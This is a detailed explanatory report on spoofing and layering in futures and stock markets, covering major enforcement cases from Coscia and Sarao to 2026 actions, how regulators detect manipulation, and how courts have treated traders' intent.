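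The court also distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful ones that may disappear quickly. For example, the exchange cancels a fill-or-kill order unless it trades in full at once, but the trader who sends it hopes it will trade. The judges said Coscia intended to cancel his large orders in every case. This is close to the distinction between conditional and unconditional intent that Thompson Coburn had proposed a year earlier. Of the three cancellation triggers, the timer best fits unconditional intent, because it guaranteed the program would withdraw a large order even if nothing in the market changed.

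Coscia argued that his orders were not fraudulent because an order anyone can accept is not a false statement. The court replied, quoting the prosecution, that he had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The orders were real, but he had used them to give a false picture of where the market was going. He also objected to the test for whether a deception matters in law. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the deception could influence its target, while Coscia wanted a test based on what a reasonable trader would consider important. The court thought the evidence, including the tricked algorithms, met either test, and it did not ask whether the firms should have written better programs.

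In 2009 a judge in Texas dismissed charges over bids for propane because the bidders were "willing and able to follow through on all of the bids". The Seventh Circuit distinguished that decision from Coscia's case without calling it wrong, saying only that the propane traders, unlike Coscia, had not built a program to avoid trading. Someone who misleads a trading model with orders they are content to see filled could therefore cite the propane case in the United States, as they could cite the Timber Hill case in Norway.

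### Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Singh Sarao is the best-known spoofer, mainly because of his link to the flash crash of May 6, 2010. He traded E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on an index of large American companies, from his parents' house in west London. The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year* reports that for about five years he used a program to place huge sell orders and quickly cancel them. The U.S. Department of Justice says he admitted to making at least $12.8 million this way.

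British police arrested Navinder Sarao in April 2015 on 22 US charges, and he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* adds that he showed investigators how to recognise spoofing in the order book.

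On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell more than 600 points in five minutes. How much Sarao contributed to the crash remains disputed. His lawyers, Dechert (2020), call his part in it "alleged", and the Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades may have contributed. The joint SEC and CFTC report of September 2010 traced the crash mainly to one large investor's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts when traders were already nervous, and did not mention Sarao. He also spoofed for years without another such crash. His sell orders plausibly made a weak market look weaker, but they were not enough to cause the crash by themselves.

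### Oystacher's flips

Igor Oystacher, the founder of the Chicago firm 3Red Trading, placed his orders by hand, using a mouse whose left button sent large orders and right button sent small ones. The CFTC sued him and the firm in 2015, alleging that he used the large orders to attract other traders to one side of the book and then traded against them.

Suppose there are bids for 100 contracts at the best price. A trader adds bids for 400 behind them, and programs that read the order book add another 50. The trader then sends an order to sell 150 contracts at the same price. As it arrives, an exchange function that stops people from trading with themselves cancels the trader's 400 bids, so the sale goes to the other 150. Oystacher usually completed this "flip" within about a millisecond, leaving the programs no time to withdraw. Coscia's victims traded with a small order that was already waiting,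 whereas Oystacher's had joined his false orders and were still in the queue when he traded against them.

Oystacher's defence was that he kept changing his mind as the market changed. The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, reasoned that if surprises caused the flips, nothing unusual should precede them, but he found a consistent build-up. In crude oil, five seconds before an average flip, Oystacher was entering 17 contracts per second on the side he was about to cancel. In the last second, he entered 74. The share of those orders that were icebergs fell from 56% to about 2%, so nearly all of them were fully visible just before he cancelled. The defence's expert, Daniel Fischel, objected that averages cannot show what happened in any particular trade. That is true, but a merely indecisive trader should not produce such averages in several different markets.

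In July 2016 the judge in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, found Bessembinder's evidence persuasive but declined to stop Oystacher from trading before the trial. By then 3Red had limited how much of his orders others could see and had made him wait one second between cancelling an order and placing the opposite one. The judge thought these limits, with some of her own, made further violations unlikely, although she was troubled that he had carried on after warnings and penalties from several exchanges. Oystacher and 3Red settled that December, agreeing to pay $2.5 million and accept a monitor for three years, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016).

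### Whether the owner of a deceived program deserves protection

John Arnold, a former energy trader, argued in a 2015 column that spoofing mainly hurts fast traders who react to other people's orders. Those who take this view often add that such traders deserve little sympathy. A fast firm that detects a pension fund's purchases can buy first and make the fund pay more, a complaint that the Seventh Circuit quoted in its account of high-frequency trading. False orders make this strategy riskier for the fast firm, while a slow investor who ignores momentary changes in the order book loses little. The argument also holds that the fast firm can always write a better program, and that it has less reason to do so if the courts protect it.

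This argument is convincing for Timber Hill. The firm's program changed prices after a trade of any size, which was a plain mistake, and the firm corrected it. The legal risk to Larsen and Veiby did not improve the program.

The argument is much weaker for the firms that Oystacher deceived. Richard May, Citadel's head of proprietary trading in fixed income, currencies and commodities, testified that the firm's programs relied partly on "book pressure", which is much the same as order-book imbalance. They did so, he said, because Citadel had no better way to judge whether buyers outnumbered sellers. Gould and Bonart's results suggest that this was reasonable. A program that ignored book pressure would be harder to deceive but would forecast less accurately when nobody was spoofing.

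The firms tried to improve their defences. In 2013 May's team wrote a program that searched for moments when more than half of the displayed volume on one side of the order book vanished just before a large trade on the other. CGT Analytics, a smaller market maker, built a tool to detect spoofing before its own programs traded. Its head futures trader, Matthew Wasko, still reported losses of about $100,000 between January 2013 and January 2015. The opposing trade came two to eight milliseconds after the false orders vanished, and his programs almost never cancelled in time.

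Both firms also traded less. Citadel, one of the five largest traders in E-mini futures, cut its activity there by more than half in 2013, and by 15% when the pattern returned in 2015. CGT Analytics sometimes switched its programs off. These cutbacks are the best evidence in these cases that spoofing affects more than its immediate victims, because other investors trade with such firms and may pay more when they withdraw.

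This testimony still comes from interested parties. Citadel's estimate that it lost millions includes profits it might have made, and Wasko stood to receive a whistleblower's reward if the CFTC won. Neither witness's figures show whether the gap between the best bid and offer widened for everyone else. In a market as busy as E-mini futures, competitors may have replaced much of what Citadel withdrew.

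The evidence on volatility comes mostly from Oslo, where small trades moved the prices of thinly traded shares enough for the exchange to halt trading in one of them. The majority in that case considered the disturbance brief and mostly harmless. Tønder pointed out that the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

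People who aren't fast traders can also lose to a spoofer. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that anyone who traded with Coscia's small orders got a worse price than they otherwise would have. A copper producer who sold to him at 32,750 without using a program would have lost out just as Citadel did.

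## How exchanges and regulators find spoofing, 2010 to 2026

The firms that lost money to Oystacher could see large orders disappear, but they could not tell from the public feed who had placed them. The exchange could, because an order message usually includes the broker, the account and an identifier for the person or program that entered it. The exchange publishes almost none of this. Surveillance software uses these private records to rebuild the order book and flag suspicious sequences of orders, and analysts decide which alerts to pursue.

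### From order messages to an alert

This invented log shows the earlier layering example as an exchange might record it. Before the log starts, other traders are offering 500 shares at each of the four prices from $100.01 to $100.04.

| Line | Time | Account | Operator | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | A17 | 04 | Bid for 500 at $100.00 |
| 2 | 10:00:00.400 | A17 | 04 | Offer 3,000 at $100.02 |
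| 3 | 10:00:00.410 | A17 | 04 | Offer 3,000 at $100.03 |
| 4 | 10:00:00.420 | A17 | 04 | Offer 3,000 at $100.04 |
| 5 | 10:00:00.650 | B62 | 11 | Sell 500 at $100.00; trades with line 1 |
| 6 | 10:00:00.700 | A17 | 04 | Cancel line 2 |
| 7 | 10:00:00.705 | A17 | 04 | Cancel line 3 |
| 8 | 10:00:00.710 | A17 | 04 | Cancel line 4 |

The account and operator columns let the software group everything operator 04 did and measure it.

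Size is usually the most obvious feature. Operator 04 added 9,000 shares to the 2,000 that others were offering, and so supplied 82% of the shares offered at those four prices. The operator's offers were 18 times as large as the operator's own bid. They stood for 290 to 300 milliseconds without trading, and the operator began cancelling them 50 milliseconds after the bid traded.

Eight lines are too few to show repetition, so the software searches the rest of the day for similar sequences. A single sequence could be a coincidence, but coincidence is a poor explanation if operator 04 did the same thing 40 times, sometimes with small bids and large offers and sometimes the reverse.

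A simple rule might raise an alert when one operator supplies more than half of one side of the book, cancels within a second, and gets a fill on the other side in the meantime, at least ten times in a day. Each threshold is a compromise between missing spoofers and flagging honest traders. The one-second limit would have caught nearly all of Coscia's large orders but missed most of Swift Trade's, which stood for 18 seconds on average. A one-minute limit would catch both, along with many more honest traders who had changed their minds. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading*, a summary of what its examiners find at brokers, lists thresholds "set too low or too high to identify meaningful activity" among the common faults. It also criticises firms that never revisit their thresholds as their business or the market changes.

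### What happens after an alert

An alert means only that some orders matched a rule, so the analyst first looks for an honest explanation. Operator 04 might be a market maker. When someone sells to a market maker, it may take the sale as a sign that the price is about to fall and replace its offers with lower ones. That would also produce a fill followed at once by cancellations on the other side. The analyst can check whether lower offers followed, whether the operator's offers ever trade, and whether its bids and offers are usually about the same size. Operator 04 fails the first check because the log shows no new offers after line 8.

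If the exchange finds no innocent explanation, it asks the broker who the client is and what the orders were for. The answers can become evidence, as Coscia's did. An exchange can discipline the people who trade on it, but it cannot bring a federal case, so it refers serious matters to the CFTC or the SEC. FINRA refers traders outside its jurisdiction to the SEC.

Futures exchanges do most of the initial searching. CFTC chairman Michael Selig told Congress in April 2026 that exchanges are the "first line of defence" and his agency is the second, according to FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks* (2026).

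### Who can see which orders

The log is easy to read because all the orders went to one exchange. FINRA (2026) told the SEC in a letter that the United States has 29 registered exchanges for shares and options, and roughly 40 alternative trading systems, which are off-exchange venues. Suppose the trader behind A17 sends the bid to one exchange and the offers to another. The first exchange records a small bid that traded, which is unremarkable. The second records three offers withdrawn after 0.3 seconds, with no trade on the other side. Honest traders routinely withdraw offers that quickly, and neither exchange's software raises an alert.

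A broker that handled both halves could still put them together. A trader who uses two brokers avoids this too.

| Who | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange | Every order sent to it, with identifiers | The same trader's orders elsewhere |
| A broker | Its clients' orders, wherever it sends them | Orders those clients send through other brokers |
| FINRA and the SEC | Orders in US shares and options, across exchanges and brokers | Futures, and clients' names unless a broker supplies them |
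| The CFTC | Trading on futures exchanges | Shares and share options |

FINRA and the SEC monitor trading across the market with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and options. After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC found that its data was not good enough to rebuild that afternoon's order books. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Audit Trail, and they declared it complete in July 2024.

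According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report to the consolidated audit trail when each order arrived, where it went next, and whether someone changed, cancelled or executed it. The system matches the order numbers in these reports to connect a broker's record of sending an order to the exchange's record of receiving it, then gives the whole chain one identifier. Each customer also has a code, which lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers.

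Older sources were much less useful for finding spoofing. Regulators still use "blue sheets", records that brokers supply on request, but these cover only executed trades. In the example above, they would show the purchase of 500 shares but not the 9,000 offered for sale. FINRA's previous audit trail contained orders, but not activity on the exchanges. FINRA had to collect that from each exchange under separate agreements and convert it to a common format.

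### What FINRA found at Lek Securities

The best published evidence for searching across exchanges comes from the case against Lek Securities, a New York broker. Its most lucrative customer was Avalon, a day-trading firm run from Kyiv with traders mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia. NYSE Arca's *Department of Enforcement v. Lek Securities Corporation and Samuel Frederik Lek* (2019) gives the counts from FINRA's surveillance, which looked for a trade on one side of the market quickly followed by cancellations on the other.

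| Period | Type of search | Instances of layering at Lek |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 to July 2012 | Each exchange separately | 5,538 |
| August 2012 to June 2015 | Across exchanges | 1,213,658 |
| August 2012 to June 2015 | Across exchanges, with the cancelled orders at another firm | 485,011 |

FINRA went from finding about 260 instances a month to about 34,700, even without counting the pairs of firms. Some of the increase may reflect more layering, and FINRA added some exchanges to the wider search only in 2014. But a roughly 130-fold increase is hard to explain unless the separate searches had been missing most of the layering.

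In one episode from November 2012, the best offer for a stock was 12,000 shares at $6.78. Over 42 seconds, Avalon sent 60 offers totaling 600,000 shares to several exchanges. The best bid and offer each fell by two cents, and Avalon then bought 58,800 shares at the lower price. Avalon's offers totaled 50 times the volume at the original best offer price, but no single exchange received all of them.

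During the wider search, Lek accounted for 0.07% of the market's order volume but 14.79% of the cancelled orders that FINRA classed as false. FINRA classed one in 13 of Lek's orders this way, compared with one in 3,143 at all other firms.

### The broker's duty

Lek could see Avalon's orders on every exchange it sent them to, and FINRA requires brokers like Lek to review trades for signs of manipulation and investigate suspicious ones promptly. According to allegations summarised by the SEC (2019), Lek relaxed its controls against layering after Avalon complained, and improved its technology to help Avalon trade.

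The SEC's 2017 complaint suggests why. Avalon brought Lek more in commissions and fees than any other customer between 2012 and 2016. Sergey Pustelnik, who secretly helped run Avalon, was also one of the Lek employees responsible for its account, and he took half of the commissions. The SEC also alleged that Avalon's traders varied their methods, apparently to avoid detection by regulators and by other traders who might react.

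In October 2019 a judge approved a settlement that required Lek to pay a $1 million penalty plus about $526,000 in profits and interest, and to hire an outside monitor for three years. Its chief executive, Sam Lek, paid $420,000 and accepted a ban from the industry, with a right to reapply after ten years. Both admitted that Avalon's trading had broken the law. Avalon, Pustelnik and his partner lost at trial, and each had to pay $7.5 million. The SEC (2022) reports that an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022.

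Enforcement took longer than detection. FINRA's software was already flagging layering at Lek in November 2010, but the SEC alleged that Avalon kept going until at least September 2016. The appeal ended almost six years later.

Avalon also ran a second scheme that a layering alert would not have caught, because the share trades were real. It bought and sold shares at a loss to move the prices of their options, and made more on the options than it lost on the shares. To find such a scheme, software has to connect losing trades in one market with profitable trades in another. A human or automated reviewer at a broker can do this. When Avalon's partners moved the scheme to a different broker for part of 2013, that broker noticed it and objected.

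The jury found that this scheme was also manipulation. For shares at least, the verdict weakens the argument that an order cannot be manipulative if the trader is willing to have it filled. If programs were setting the option prices, Avalon's share trades were adversarial order flow, though the complaint does not depend on whether they were. The SEC alleged that the trades had no legitimate economic purpose, and the deliberate losses supported that claim. Someone whose misleading orders also made money directly would be harder to convict.

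### FINRA's report cards

In 2016 FINRA began sending brokers monthly report cards on possible layering and spoofing by them or their clients, so that brokers could act before a formal investigation finished.

FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report* explains that, for every suspicious episode, each card lists the stock, the date, the number and total size of the orders, the venues, and the times and best prices at the first and last order. The card also states whether the broker handled the layering or the trade that benefited from it. If another firm handled the other half, a random number replaces that firm's name. The number stays the same from month to month, so a broker can notice that one unnamed firm keeps appearing opposite its client.

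The cards treat layering, which follows the pattern in the log, separately from "quote spoofing". FINRA uses the second term for a scheme closer to Oystacher's flip, in which a trader entices others to join false orders at a better price, cancels the false orders, and trades against the people who joined. The software doesn't require the events in either scheme to happen in exactly the usual sequence, which makes it harder for a trader to avoid detection by reordering the steps.

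A card is not a finding that anyone broke a rule, and FINRA continues its own investigation in parallel. The card gives an honest broker information it could not get by itself. It would have made little difference at a broker like Lek, which was loosening its controls to keep a customer. FINRA also has a faster remedy for persistent cases. Its rule on disruptive quoting defines two patterns of trading and creates an expedited procedure for ordering a firm or person to stop.

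### The Audit Trail in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the Consolidated Audit Trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take over the system from the exchanges and FINRA, and Congress would fund it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would keep submitting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

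The main dispute over the Audit Trail is about its cost and who controls it. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $56 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million. Costs are higher than estimated partly because the system handles more data than expected. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the number planned for. Major decisions need 19 of 28 votes, and FINRA complains that two groups of affiliated exchanges can be enough to block one. FINRA supports a takeover by the SEC, provided that FINRA keeps access to the data.

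To protect privacy, the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names and addresses in the Audit Trail, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete those already stored. An analyst can still see that the bid and the offers in the log carry the same customer code, but must ask a broker whose code it is.

Clock accuracy is a further limit, because the proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks only within 50 milliseconds of the official time. Two compliant firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. In the log, the first cancellation came 50 milliseconds after the fill, so the two events could appear in the wrong order if their times came only from different firms' clocks. An exchange's own timestamps avoid this problem for orders that stayed on that exchange. Oystacher's flips took about a millisecond and would be very difficult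 to reconstruct from brokers' clocks alone.

In any case, those flips happened in futures, which the Audit Trail does not cover. Neither would it have helped with Coscia or Sarao.

### The CFTC's tools

For years, the CFTC found spoofing in futures markets through referrals, tips and its own staff's analysis. In January 2018 it announced eight spoofing and manipulation actions on one day, the product of a new Spoofing Task Force. Deutsche Bank paid $30 million, then the CFTC's largest penalty for spoofing. UBS paid $15 million and HSBC $1.6 million. In *Statement of CFTC Director of Enforcement James McDonald*, McDonald (2018) credited some of the discoveries to data analysis that the agency had developed over the previous year, and thanked CME Group for its help. Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing Enforcement* reports that around the same time the CFTC moved its surveillance unit,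 which searched the trading data, into the enforcement division.

In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it was replacing its 1990s surveillance system with Nasdaq's platform, which more than 50 exchanges and 20 regulators use. Its acting chairman, Caroline Pham, said this would give the agency automated alerts and cross-market analytics "for the first time", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025). Her statement implies that CFTC staff previously had to decide for themselves where to look, or rely on exchanges or informants to tell them.

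The CFTC also has fewer people to follow up on alerts. It had 543 full-time staff in April 2026, down 23% from 708 at the end of fiscal 2024, though it hopes to return to 650. Selig told Congress that AI and automation were making the agency more efficient. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* notes that the CFTC's inventory listed only three uses of AI, and that when a member of Congress asked for details, Selig pointed to Microsoft's office software as well as surveillance tools. He has since said that the agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The CFTC has not published figures showing whether the new tools find more spoofing than the old ones.

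### What is known about false alarms

Nasdaq (2025) reports that its AI tool identified 80% of the pump-and-dump schemes in a historical sample during an eight-month pilot with Saudi Arabia's market regulator. This is one of the few published performance figures for AI in market surveillance, but it does not cover spoofing. In a pump-and-dump, people drive up the price of a share, often by luring in other buyers, and then sell their own holdings. This can take days or weeks and leaves a large rise and fall in the price. A spoof can be over in less than a second and move the price by one tick, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the tool would detect spoofing.

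The 80% figure also covers only schemes that the tool should have found, not false alarms, so a tool that flagged every stock on every day would score 100%. Nasdaq says its AI reduces false alarms but does not say by how much.

No US exchange or regulator appears to publish how many spoofing alerts it raises in a year, or what share flag innocent trading. FINRA's report cards give each broker its own count, but FINRA does not release totals. The available numbers come from enforcement cases, such as the London exchange's alert counts for Swift Trade's brokers. Regulators brought these cases because the trading was bad, so the alerts in them are more likely to be correct than most.

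Lek is the only one of these cases with a published check. FINRA requested trading data for 224 of the stocks in which it had detected layering, and confirmed layering in 217. Lek had not supplied enough data to decide the other seven. The result is limited evidence of accuracy because FINRA was checking a broker it already suspected and reported the outcome by stock, so a few clear episodes among thousands of alerts could be enough to confirm a stock.

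The closest thing to a market-wide figure is FINRA's count of one suspicious order in every 3,143 at firms other than Lek. FINRA did not say how many of those orders came from manipulators and how many from honest traders whose cancellations fit the pattern. Some brokers seem to have trouble distinguishing the two even among their own clients. FINRA's examiners have found firms that reviewed alerts late, assigned too few trained people to the work, or kept no record of the reviewers' conclusions.

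## Proving intent, from traders' messages to learning algorithms, 2018 to 2026

Surveillance records can show that a trader placed large orders and cancelled them, but the American spoofing ban depends on what the trader intended when placing them. Intent was unusually easy to prove in Coscia's case because he had paid a programmer to write his plan into code. From 2018, federal prosecutors pursued precious-metals traders at several large banks who had entered their orders by hand, so there was no program to examine.

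### The precious-metals trials

The traders dealt in metals futures on CME Group exchanges, and all used much the same method. They entered the genuine order as an iceberg and placed a large, fully visible false order on the other side of the book. Edward Bases and John Pacilio sometimes split the work, with one placing the iceberg and the other the false orders.

| Traders | Bank | Convicted of | Acquitted of | Lost appeal |
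|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Vorley, Cedric Chanu | Deutsche Bank | Wire fraud | Conspiracy | July 2022 |
| Edward Bases, John Pacilio | Bank of America Merrill Lynch | Wire fraud and conspiracy; Pacilio also of commodities fraud | Bases: commodities fraud; Pacilio: spoofing | October 2023 |
| Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak | JPMorgan | Spoofing, attempted price manipulation, wire fraud, commodities fraud | Racketeering and conspiracy | August 2025 |
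| Christopher Jordan | JPMorgan, then Credit Suisse | Wire fraud | None | August 2025 |

Wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to defraud, appears in every row. Judge Flaum (2022), in the *Appendix* to Vorley and Chanu's Supreme Court petition, sets out the time limits that made it attractive to prosecutors. They have ten years to charge wire fraud that affects a financial institution, but five to bring charges under the spoofing ban, which took effect only in July 2011. Vorley and Chanu were charged in July 2018 over trading between 2009 and 2011, so the spoofing ban was of little use to prosecutors. The two men complained that the government was using an old fraud law to ban spoofing retroactively.

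The choice of charge also changed what prosecutors had to prove. Under the spoofing ban, intent to cancel is enough. For wire fraud, they also had to prove deception, and most of the argument on appeal was about whether there had been any.

Vorley, Chanu, Bases and Pacilio were each sentenced to a year and a day. The JPMorgan prosecutors tried a more ambitious theory, that Smith and Nowak had taken part in racketeering, but the jury rejected it. Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme*, describe this theory as rare.

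### What counted as evidence of intent

Prosecutors usually began with the fill ratio, which is the number of contracts traded divided by the number ordered.

| Traders | Genuine orders | Visible orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |
| Vorley and Chanu | close to 90% | 0.2% |

At Smith's ratio, about two of every 1,000 contracts in his visible orders would have traded. Smith and Nowak's figures come from 100 episodes that the prosecution presented at trial. Episodes picked because they look like spoofing will naturally contain large orders that traded very little, so the rest of a trader's record matters too. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Gregg Smith*, notes that Smith and Nowak's broader trading showed the same pattern. The finance expert Kumar Venkataraman also told the jury that they had used the strategy "again and again".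 A trader who wanted those orders filled would have had no rational reason to keep using a method that almost never filled them.

Traders' messages helped explain the trading data. In chats, Bases, Pacilio and a colleague discussed placing orders "not intended to be executed" in order to "push" or "goose" the price. Chanu congratulated another trader on tricking an algorithm. Smith and Nowak were less direct in their chats, but they named the orders they wanted filled, and prosecutors could match these with large orders that appeared and vanished on the opposite side of the market at the same time.

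Some messages are harder to interpret. In 2007 Vorley complained about a rival bank's "spofing" and called it illegal. The defence said he was referring to phone calls banks used to make to each other, asking for both a buying and a selling price, in which the caller sometimes gave a false impression of which one they wanted. The trial judge let the jury decide what Vorley had meant.

Former colleagues then gave evidence of intent that the order records could not provide. John Edmonds, who sat next to Smith and Nowak, testified that they had taught him to spoof and that Smith complained when someone traded with his large orders. Christian Trunz testified that he once saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen after such a trade. These reactions suggest that Smith did not want the orders filled, since a trader who did would have no reason to be angry. Both witnesses had admitted to spoofing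 and were cooperating with the authorities, which gave them a motive to help the prosecution, but their accounts agreed with each other and with the fill ratios.

Traders could sometimes infer a colleague's intent from the office's rules. Deutsche Bank allowed only one person at a time to be active in a given market, so that traders would not confuse one another. David Liew, who worked with Vorley and Chanu, testified that he had good reason to think a colleague was helping him sell if the colleague knew he was selling, placed buy orders without saying anything, and quickly cancelled them.

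False explanations were also useful evidence, since people seldom invent one for conduct they think is harmless. Before a compliance review, Nowak told Trunz to remember that "every order we placed, we intended to trade". In 2010 Jordan swore to the CFTC that he cancelled orders only if he had changed his mind or made a mistake. Eight years later he told an FBI agent that he had placed orders he meant to cancel, in order to mislead the market and "outperform the algorithms". He added that he hadn't thought this was wrong. The judge kept that remark from the jury, and the appeal court agreed, because ignorance of the law is no defence to wire fraud.

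Prosecutors may use evidence of intent from one period to prove intent in another. Pacilio's revealing chats dated from his years at Bank of America, but the commodities-fraud charge concerned trades he made later at Morgan Stanley. A former colleague testified that the later trades followed exactly the same pattern, though he did not say what Pacilio intended at that point. In *United States v. John Pacilio*, Judge Brennan (2023) held that the jury could infer that a trader who kept trading the same way still had the same purpose.

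The evidence still left room for doubt. Vorley and Chanu's jury sent several notes saying it was deadlocked, and Smith and Nowak's jury announced after a week that it could not agree, though both juries eventually reached verdicts. On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that the evidence fitted innocence equally well, but appeal judges ask only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted. The Seventh Circuit's rulings therefore show that this kind of evidence is sufficient for a conviction, but not that another jury would have found it convincing.

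### Whether an order open to execution can be a false statement

Bases summed up the main defence in July 2013, the day after his supervisor told staff that British regulators had fined Coscia, when he wrote to a colleague, "They were real orders." Anyone could have traded with them, and the bank would have had to honour the trade. Vorley and Chanu added that their orders were easier to accept than Coscia's because they had placed them by hand and left them standing for longer. On this view, a trader who places an order tells the market only that he will trade at a certain price, which was true of these orders, and what he hopes will happen is private.

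Trade associations, including the Futures Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, supported Vorley and Chanu's attempt to have the charges dismissed. They warned that the prosecutors' theory could cover legitimate commercial conduct.

Flaum rejected the defence in three steps. A half-truth or a misleading omission can be enough for fraud, even without an outright lie. A trader who places an order signals an intent to buy or sell, though not a promise never to cancel, so a trader who secretly plans to cancel is telling a half-truth. The half-truth is material, meaning that it can influence other people's decisions, because influencing them is the whole purpose of the false order.

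The second step depends on what traders understand an order to mean. Bases and Pacilio argued that an order shows only a willingness to trade, not a wish to. CME's Rule 432 at the time banned manipulation and fraud without mentioning spoofing, and the trial judge found it ambiguous. CME officials testified that every order was supposed to be genuine, but the defence said CME had never published that interpretation. Brennan replied that breaking the rule was not itself the crime, and that several futures traders had testified that they understood orders had to be genuine. The objection is weaker for trades since 2014, when CME's Rule 575 expressly prohibited orders that a trader intends to cancel.

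Bases and Pacilio also cited the Texas propane case, whose dismissal another appeals court had upheld in 2011. Brennan distinguished it for the same reason the Seventh Circuit had given in Coscia's case.

Smith, Nowak and Jordan made a different argument on appeal. Some appeal courts had held that a lie is fraud only if it concerns an essential part of the bargain, such as the price or quality of the goods. The traders argued that spoofing was not fraud under this rule, because anyone who traded with a spoofer's genuine order received exactly the futures contract they had agreed to, at the agreed price, and was misled only about supply and demand. In 2025, before the appeal was decided, the Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Kousisis v. United States*, a case about a painting contractor that had lied about where it would buy supplies. The court held that a lie that tricks someone into handing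 over money can be fraud even if they get what they paid for.

Kirsch thought the argument would have failed anyway. A spoofer deceives the person on the other side of the trade through the market rather than by lying to them directly, so Kirsch compared spoofing to frauds that undermine the integrity of prices for everyone. That reasoning suits markets full of trading programs, because nobody has to find a person who read the false order and believed it.

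Finally, Smith and Nowak returned to the distinction between conditional and unconditional intent, arguing that the evidence showed at most a plan to cancel the large orders if the genuine ones traded. The trial judge had told the jury that a conviction required an unconditional purpose to cancel, and the jury convicted them. Kirsch called the word "unconditional" redundant. A trader who is willing to trade an order under some conditions does not have the intent to cancel that the ban requires, while a spoofer who waits for the genuine order to trade before cancelling is carrying out the scheme. Intent depends on whether the trader placed the order to trade it or to move the market.

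In all of these rulings, the fraud theory depends on a secret intent to cancel. Someone who places adversarial orders and is happy to have them filled has no such intent, so the rulings give prosecutors little help.

### JPMorgan's settlement

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million over spoofing in metals and US Treasury futures, the largest sum the CFTC had ever obtained. *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case* (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020) reports that the bank admitted wrongdoing by 15 traders over eight years. The CFTC (2020) divided the total into a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in restitution, and $172.0 million in profits the bank had to give up.

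The CFTC counted hundreds of thousands of false orders between 2008 and 2016 and found that the heads of both trading desks had taken part. Some of the trading also crossed markets. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut, describes thousands of unlawful episodes in Treasury futures and in the separate market for the bonds themselves. Prosecutors charged the bank with wire fraud but agreed to defer the case.

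The CFTC also faulted JPMorgan's futures brokerage for failing to supervise its staff. The bank's own surveillance had raised alerts, CME and the CFTC had made inquiries, and one of its traders had alleged misconduct, yet nobody stopped the spoofing. Early in the investigation, the bank's answers to some requests misled the CFTC. To establish the supervision failure, the agency had to show only that the bank responded inadequately to the warnings, not that any supervisor wanted false orders in the market.

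### The cases of 2026

Recent spoofing cases involve less money, and none of the ones below went to trial. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader who ran an investment fund, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026), he spoofed more than 3,000 times between October 2021 and November 2024 and made about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 each time. The SEC (2026) alleged that he manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, certificates that let Americans trade shares in foreign companies. His trading reportedly made up all of the volume in one of these receipts on two days in January 2023.

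Wang placed his false orders through one broker and his genuine ones through another. He told investigators that he had tried "to walk the price up [to] my advantage". Prosecutors also had notes from his computer about concealing his trading, which supported their case that he knew what he was doing. He faced up to five years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 30 September 2026.

In its complaint against Frank Cerisano, a former owner of a Las Vegas trading firm, the SEC (2026) alleges that a compliance officer at his broker warned him in writing three times in early 2021, defining spoofing and layering and explaining which of his orders fitted the definitions. The broker closed his account that May. Cerisano then opened accounts elsewhere and carried on until April 2025, usually placing his false orders through one broker and his genuine orders through another.

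He preferred the hours before the market opens and after it closes, when few people trade. The complaint reconstructs about 11 minutes on the evening of 10 January 2025, in the shares of an exchange-traded fund:

| Step | False orders | Effect on the best price | Genuine trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine offers, 5,600 shares in total | Best offer fell from $62.04 to $61.65 | Bought 15,700 shares at an average of $61.67 |
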